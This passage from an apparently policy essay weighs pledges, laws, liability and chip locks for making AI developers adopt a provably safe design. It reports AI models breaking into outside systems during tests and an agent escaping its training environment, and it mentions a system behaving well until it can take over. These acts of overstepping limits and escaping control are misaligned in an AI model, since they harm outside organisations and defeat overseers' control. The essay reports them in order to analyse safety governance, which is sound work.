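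| Company safety frameworks | The company that writes each one | Fairly specific tests and safeguards, which the company can rewrite | Changes to the text are visible, but internal decisions mostly are not | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the framework binding |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six American companies | Four layers of controls and audits | Rarely; companies need not publish audit results | Bad publicity |

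All four do worst on the last test. The Seoul commitments have the widest membership and the most demanding promise, but each company sets its own limits on risk, so it could comply by setting a limit it never expects to reach. Signing is also a poor guide to later conduct. Mistral signed in Seoul and still came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades.

### What companies did after signing

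Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

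The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first with 83%, followed by Google with 80% and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and no other company reached 60%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

The scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, although some got those points only because they made no such products. They averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report faults, and 17% for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting weights. This is worrying for the adoption problem, because a criminal who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards.

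A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies hadn't agreed to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. But for each indicator on model weights, at least one company had published something that satisfied it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare each company's behaviour before and after, ideally alongside similar companies that hadn't signed.

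The vague wording made scoring harder. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. The July 2023 promises also applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have ignored them. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best.

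Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public checking. For example, each signatory could report publicly after six months on what it had done. Following the same advice, a pledge to use the safe design could require each signatory to list the systems the pledge applies to, publish what the proof establishes and assumes, and let an outsider confirm that the system in use is the one the proof covers.

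Signatories could also penalize breaches without waiting for a law. Each might deposit money with a third party and lose it if an auditor found a breach. If a company would gain $400 million by abandoning the safe design, and the auditor would catch half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. A company that wanted others to trust its promise would have some reason to agree to the deposit, so a refusal would suggest that it might not keep the promise.

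### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills two pages, one of them for signatures. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
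2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord sets no penalties and creates no new regulations, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the signatories had already adopted several of the practices it calls for.

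The best defence of the Accord is that it was quick. The companies signed within three months of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed, and a treaty could take longer. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg defends the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's Amodei also called it a start, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with the reaction of Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the job as done. A quick agreement is most useful if it leads to a stronger one, and it could do harm if politicians use it as a reason not to go further.

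Of the four layers, the board committee might add the most. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring would not have helped much if the executives ignored the results. A committee that heard directly from the people giving the warnings might have intervened, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

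Developers can limit what outside auditors publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and it is a general problem for audits in a race, because outsiders often need the same facts that rivals want.

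One solution is to give evaluators more access and let them report breaches without publishing trade secrets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This would make outsiders more likely to detect a breach, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Amodei appears to want more than a voluntary arrangement, since Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists evaluators with employee-like access among Amodei's principles for legislation.

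As Gan points out, the Accord sets no limit on speed, so even good audits would not stop labs from racing. In Gan's model, if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because labs would also devote more compute to capability research, leaving less for their customers. If a common rule also held labs to the speed that was best for them as a group, the risk would be 4%.

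An agreement on speed could conflict with competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards that the signatories have promised may raise antitrust concerns. US guidance allows authorities to weigh the benefits of joint standards against the harm to competition, so an agreement on safety would probably be easier to defend than one on prices or output. Companies that want to adopt the safe design together should get legal advice before agreeing on a date, because a rival or customer could challenge the agreement.

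### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival behaves badly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows this if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

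Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its requirements if another developer had passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it went further and rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

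The companies' main reason for not committing alone is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. If a dangerous system is already available, a second company's safeguards won't stop people from misusing it. Anthropic has also argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Gan's model gives this argument some support, since one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, though a quarter of a large reduction in risk is still worth having.

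The trouble is that these clauses link companies' failures together. Suppose six developers use the safe design, and each has a 5% chance per year of dropping it for reasons of its own. Without any clauses, an average of 0.3 companies drop it in the first year. Now suppose each would also drop it as soon as any other did. The chance that at least one company starts the process is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%,

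and then all six drop it. The average number is now 6 × 0.26 ≈ 1.6, about five times as many. A false rumour could have the same effect, so the problem is worse if companies can't see what their rivals are really doing.

Each company can add little to the danger even when the total is large. If each company's unsafe system has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, each company that relaxes its safeguards adds at most two percentage points to the risk, but all six together raise it to about 11%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, but it ties the company's minimum standard to the worst developer's behaviour, so the minimum falls each time that developer cuts its safeguards.

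Some clause of this kind is defensible. A company that promised never to respond to its rivals might lose all its customers and influence, so few companies would sign such a promise. The threat of a response could also deter a rival from cutting corners, because the rival would gain less of an advantage. But such a response is an unusually bad punishment, since it makes the public less safe. It would be better if the other companies, their customers and their suppliers refused to do business with the rival.

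A pledge to use the safe design could include a narrower clause that lets a company relax its safeguards only if an outside body finds that a rival has broken the rule. The relaxation would cover only the affected products and would expire after, say, 90 days unless the body renewed it. If companies began using the clause on the basis of press reports, or never restored their safeguards afterwards, that would be a sign that the norm was breaking down.

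### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more ambitious norm on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models after an AI agent got out of a closed training environment, and the two men said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

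Such limits would favor the safe design. A developer who could prove that its system was beneficial would have strong evidence of adequate safeguards and could exceed the limit, while a developer who refused the safe design would have to stay below it. The safe design would then be the quickest way forward, whereas in a race it slows developers down.

The proposal does well on the first of the four tests, at least in intention, because it is meant for every frontier developer. So far it does badly on the other three. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does offer a yardstick. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the same one a week earlier.

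Capability is measured here by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads three words in order, and just before seeing each one, it gave that word a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

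Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's record of falling loss, since OpenAI had published its record. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. Such forecasts would also be useful for a limit, because a company could predict before a training run whether it would need to stop.

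But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss measures a model after initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. This could make matters worse, because reinforcement learning follows the standard model that Russell warns against.

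A limit that relied on companies' own reports of their loss would also be easy to game. For example, a company could blend its model's predictions with random guesses, giving the model a weight of 80% and the guesses 20%. Each correct word would keep at least 80% of its former probability, so perplexity would rise by at most a factor of 1/0.8, or 25%. The company could report this worse figure, then remove the random guesses and use the original model. An inspector could easily discover the trick by examining the model, but not from the reported number alone. A subtler method would be to leave the kind of text that the test uses out of the training data, and make up for the gap later.

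The choice of test text, and how it is divided into words or parts of words, would also affect the result. A workable limit would therefore need an independent tester with its own secret text, and other measures of what the finished system can do. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements. These problems are not reasons to abandon the idea. Two competitors publishing data that companies rarely share is a small example of the visible conduct that norms need.

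### Which holdouts a norm can reach

Norms work best on developers who would use the safe design if their rivals did. They are few, they need customers and skilled staff, and they can watch each other to some extent. An agreement with good audits could also help a careless company, because auditors may find a mistake that its own staff have missed or explained away. An indifferent company would comply only while it expected to lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement.

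A sceptic may sign for good publicity and do little afterwards. The Accord also leaves out four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral), and nothing in it would stop them from selling an unsafe system to customers whom the signatories had turned away.

Armed forces can use official secrecy to hide a breach, and criminals have no good reputation to protect. A hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model at home may never have heard of the norm, although an agreement among developers not to publish dangerous models could keep hobbyists from getting them. Someone who thinks machines should replace people may resemble He Jiankui and care more about being admired by later generations than about what colleagues disapprove of.

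## Making the safe design a legal condition of deployment

A law can bind developers who would never sign a pledge. Lawmakers have to choose whether to require the safe design itself or a level of safety, and whether to approve systems before release or punish developers for harm afterwards. The law might cover every developer or only large ones, and it might apply once a company uses a system internally or only when it releases the system to the public.

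### A named design or a level of safety

A law that requires a specific safe design is fairly easy to check. Inspectors confirm that a system follows the design and that its proof is valid, and they don't have to estimate the probability of a disaster. But such a law would forbid a better design invented later.

A law could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe and let developers decide how to stay below it. That would allow new approaches, but somebody would have to measure the probability, and developers have good reason to produce low estimates.

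Lawmakers can combine the two by setting a required level of safety and accepting the safe design as one way to reach it. A developer who wanted to use another design would have to show that it was at least as safe. American aviation rules work a little like this, since a regulator can accept an unusual feature that provides an "equivalent level of safety". This is probably the best option for getting a safe design adopted, because it makes the design the quickest route to market and leaves the difficult measurements to developers who reject it. The approach would be failing if regulators kept accepting weak evidence of equivalence.

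Russell told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, that nobody yet knew enough to require a particular AI design, as regulators do with standard nuclear reactors. He said this was true of his own assistance games too. But he expected researchers to develop provably safe and beneficial AI eventually, and said governments could then make it mandatory.

### Approval before release

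In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the product for safety. Officials could seize it mainly because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and in 1962 it also required them to show that the drugs work. A company now needs permission even to start testing a drug on people. It tests the drug on larger and larger groups and can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results and approves it.

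In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for its factory, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. For large airliners, a system failure that would destroy the plane has to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by approving the safe design once, inspecting how each developer trains its models, and checking that each system in use is the one the proof covers. Drug trials would be harder to copy, because a trial limits how many people a bad drug can hurt, while an AI system that escapes from a test can hurt people who were never part of it.

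Russell argues that AI providers should have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. In his testimony, he says governments have regulated nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches reasonably well by imposing this requirement. If a provider can't meet it, Russell says, "so be it". *Affirmative safety* (2024) likewise observes that the developer bears the burden of proof in high-risk industries with mature risk management.

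Punishing harm afterwards is cheaper than requiring approval beforehand, and it doesn't delay harmless products. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Liability tends to work better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, which is true of AI developers. Regulation tends to work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit, both of which are true of a catastrophe. But slow approval might also do harm by holding back a system that would have found a cure for a disease. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

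### Red lines

Russell concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is easier to define for a plane than for an AI system. Until there is a good general definition, he would settle for behavioural red lines, specific things that a system must never do. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross them. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) gives the examples of a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. A system that crossed a red line would come off the market immediately. For open-weight models this would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

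In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Russell's proposal would have required the companies to withdraw any of those models that were on sale.

It is much easier to prove that a system will respect some red lines than others. A model can copy itself to another computer only by sending its weights there, so a developer might be able to prove that no connection out of the data centre can carry that much data. Defamation depends on whether a statement is true, which no proof about software can settle. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes concerns about whether compliance is technically feasible and whether existing enforcement is adequate. It suggests that regulators might ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A safety case is weaker than a proof, but it would at least force a developer to write down why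 it thinks a system is safe.

Russell accepts that a system could do harm without crossing any red line. Red lines would be useful mainly as a minimum standard for systems that don't follow the safe design, and as a reason for developers to learn how to control what they build.

### One chance in 100 million

A law that sets a level of safety needs a number. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes Russell, who reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, writing about nuclear war, also considers one in 100 million a year acceptable, and compares it to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike. By contrast, a 1% annual risk gives about a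 55% chance of catastrophe within an 80-year lifetime (1 − 0.99⁸⁰).

The heads of AI companies have given much higher figures for AI. According to Whitworth, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25% and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%. Russell's tolerance is a yearly figure and these are not, so comparing them requires an assumption about timing. A 20% risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about 1.1% a year, roughly a million times Russell's tolerance.

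Suppose that a regulator approves only systems with a risk of at most one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) a year. A million approved systems then add at most

10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01, or 1% a year.

How many systems a rule covers usually matters more than how strict it is. Suppose a country has 100 approved systems, which together add 0.0001% of risk a year, and one unapproved system, which adds 1%. Making the standard ten times stricter would reduce the total yearly risk by 0.00009 percentage points. Raising the chance of finding and stopping the unapproved system by one percentage point would reduce it by 0.01 points, about 110 times as much. The stricter standard would even increase the total risk if it had more than about one chance in 11,000 of driving another developer to build a similar unapproved system.

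Testing could not confirm a yearly risk of 10⁻⁸. Even 95% confidence would take about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe, added up across all systems. A proof can support a much lower figure, but only if its assumptions hold. If there is one chance in a thousand that they are false, and a system whose proof fails has a yearly risk of 1%, the system's overall yearly risk is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the tolerance. "Probing the Improbable" (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) argues more generally that when an argument produces a very small estimate of risk, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the estimate itself.

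A million systems with the same proof would all rely on the same assumption. If it were false, a catastrophe would be almost certain, so together the systems would add about 0.1% to the risk in the first year. That is far more than the tolerance implies, but only a tenth of what the lone holdout adds every year. A regulator should therefore use the number to judge the design and its assumptions, and devote most of its remaining effort to finding unapproved systems.

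### Small developers and private use

The usual argument for exempting small developers is that they can't afford to train dangerous models and that the paperwork could ruin them. The main federal bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, puts its heaviest duties on developers that spend billions. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this lets smaller innovators work on new technology instead of red tape.

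Exemptions get riskier as training methods improve. Laws often define a frontier model by the number of calculations used to train it. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about 10²⁴ in four years, and a law that still used today's threshold would no longer cover it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ but not lower it, which seems a mistake.

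Its financial thresholds also leave a gap. A developer counts as large only if both its revenue and its AI spending are high, so a start-up that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would avoid the audits. Lawmakers could instead require everyone who builds a sufficiently capable system to use the safe design, and reserve frequent audits for the biggest companies. Using the design would be easier for a small developer than writing its own safety case, as long as the design and its proof tools were free to use.

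The law also needs to cover companies' private use of their models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late. Before selling a powerful model, a company might also use it for months to speed up its own research. Drug law addresses the same problem by regulating trials as well as sales. However, internal use is harder to monitor, and requiring full approval before every small experiment would also slow down safety research. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers experiment freely with small models, and require approval before anyone trains a model above a set size or connects it to outside systems.

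### What the law requires now

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires proof that a system is safe, and none requires a particular design.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer doesn't need approval before releasing it. The Act does require an assessment before sale for some uses of AI, such as hiring, though the maker often carries it out itself. This requirement has not yet begun to apply.

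California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. The version that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes as its main difference from the other two laws.

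| Law or bill | Who has the heaviest duties | When it applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
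| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Not yet law | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register and be audited yearly on whether they follow their own frameworks. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether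 their precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. These assessments would cover internal use.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts.

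King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Under this approach, verifiers could start asking for a safe design once one existed, without a new act of Congress.

But the standard they would apply is far looser than Russell's. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $1 trillion and a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion, so the model passes, even though its risk is 500,000 times Russell's yearly limit if it all falls within one year. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an armed force could probably still have an unsafe system if it wanted one.

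The fines might be too small as well. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. If the safe design cost a company $300 million a year, the company would save money on average by ignoring the law unless its chance of being caught was at least 82% (300/365). An order to stop using the model would be a much stronger threat.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make such an order harder to get. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in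 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The draft requires the court to consider the harm from blocking the model, but not the harm from leaving it in use.

One reason to involve a court is that a government could use its power over AI to punish a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act addresses that danger with short orders and appeals, which seem better suited to an emergency. Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

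Both proposals would override state laws on frontier safety, and Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. If Congress overrides state laws without letting federal standards develop, only another act of Congress could later require a safe design.

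### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Companies facing such claims will usually want insurance, and insurers have a reason to charge more for dangerous products or refuse to cover them. Russell favours strict liability alongside prior approval. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he said technology companies have long used user agreements to avoid paying for harm, and cited a Microsoft licence that limited the company's liability to $5.

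Insurance can lead to safety standards, as it did with early electrical wiring. Fire insurers had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, set up a laboratory in Chicago with insurers' support to test electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark let insurers, shops and buyers see that a product had passed. Manufacturers wanted the mark because products without it were harder to sell. Insurers could similarly encourage AI developers to use the safe design by offering cheaper cover to those who do.

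An insurance discount is enough to make a company adopt the safe design only if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose an ordinary system has a 1% chance per year of doing $2 billion of damage, and a safe design that costs $300 million a year cuts this to 0.01%. A fair annual premium falls from $20 million to $200,000, which saves the company far less than the design costs. If the possible damage is $40 billion, the premium falls from $400 million to $4 million, and the saving exceeds the cost of the design.

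Liability stops working when the damage is more than anyone can pay, or when a catastrophe leaves no one alive to sue. A company worth $500 billion could cover only 0.5% of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and no insurer could make up the difference. The nuclear industry had a smaller version of this problem. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, so in 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay, now to about $16 billion per accident.

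Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Courts would award extra damages for small accidents that could have been far worse. If a developer's systems have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing that $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $10 billion a year. If the same carelessness causes two small accidents a year, a court could add $5 billion to the damages for each. The developer would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to. But a court would have to estimate the risk, and a system that behaved well until it could take over might never cause a small accident.

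Existing law may offer another route. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

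Unlike a claim for damages, the suit allows a court to forbid an unfair practice before it does any harm. But since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs in such cases to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it had to divert its own resources to deal with the practice. Even if the plaintiffs pass the test, a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a general consumer law while Congress is debating a specific one, and a victory would bind only the companies they sued.

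### Can anybody comply?

AI companies object that they can't obey a limit on the risk of a frontier model because nobody can measure that risk. Russell answers, in an article carried by The Verge Today, that a company can obey the limit by holding off on AGI until it has learned to build it safely. He compares the objection to one from an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating people or dropping them in the sea, and the companies tell the regulator that they can't guarantee anything because nobody knows how the birds work.

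Russell's reply is persuasive for systems that could cause a catastrophe, since a company's ignorance of a danger is no reason to let it impose that danger on others. But a requirement that nobody can meet is effectively a ban, and lawmakers who pass such a requirement should openly defend it as a ban. The objection would be much weaker once a safe design existed, because developers could comply by using it.

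### Big companies, friendly auditors and moving abroad

Licences can also protect big companies from competition. If compliance costs $200 million a year, that is 2% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion, but all of them for one that sells $200 million. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urges governments to take Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously, but not to use them as cover for entrenching American labs. But Russell testified that licences need not be onerous. An American restaurant needs about ten permits to open, yet around 50,000 restaurants open every year.

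The comparison with restaurants is weak, because a health inspection costs far less than proving an AI system safe. Publicly funded proof tools would help more. Having fewer developers might also reduce the risk, since in Gan's model of an AI race the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs. But the remaining companies would have more power and would find it easier to influence their regulator.

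That influence is a serious problem even when a regulator starts out independent. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be licensed and to show that they are independent of the industry, but still lets each developer choose its own verifier.

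Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a better arrangement in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI regulators could assign verifiers in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. A formal proof would make capture harder still, because anybody with the proof and a small checking program could repeat the check. If verifiers almost never find a serious weakness, the regulator should suspect poor verification before concluding that the systems are safe.

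Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. A country can reduce the incentive to leave by applying its rules to every system sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the European Union does. A developer that moved away would then still need the safe design to keep its customers in that country. Russell also disputes the idea that developers can escape regulation in China, and told Whitworth that developers there have to submit their systems to rigorous government testing. But the threat of losing access to a market wouldn't deter a developer that doesn't need customers. An army or a criminal group could run an unapproved system in secret, and a court could do little about it until somebody found the computers.

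## Enforcing the rule through chips and data centres

A court can order a holdout to switch off an unsafe system only after somebody has found the computers. Russell would build the rule into the computers so that they never run the system. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he said that policing the spread of software seems practically impossible, and that none of the safety research he had listed would stop someone who deliberately deployed a dangerous system. But only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. That December, in a statement to a Senate forum, Russell added that a hardware scheme could also prevent accidental deployment, so it would help with careless developers too.

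He still holds this view. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he said that hardware architects, security experts and other specialists he had consulted were "reasonably optimistic" about the idea. He told Whitworth that it was challenging but his best bet for preventing unsafe AI. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that in November he proposed that chipmakers build in a lock that nobody could remove. He was worried about open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are published.

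The lock would have to cover small clusters of chips as well as large ones, because a frontier model takes thousands of chips to train but far fewer to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips are enough to store the model. A government that watched only the biggest data centres might catch somebody training such a model, but would miss somebody running a stolen or published copy on a few chips elsewhere.

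As a first step, Russell proposes that machines check each program for a digital signature from an authorised producer before running it, as many web browsers already do. Signatures are only as reliable as the people who hold the keys. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, carried valid signatures because its makers signed it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Russell's long-term solution is for each program to carry its own proof of safety, which the hardware can check without anyone's authorisation.

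### Proof-carrying code

The technique is about thirty years old. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and under what conditions.
2. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and ships the program and the proof together.
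3. The computer works out from the program itself what would have to be true for it to be safe. A small checker then tests whether the proof establishes exactly that.
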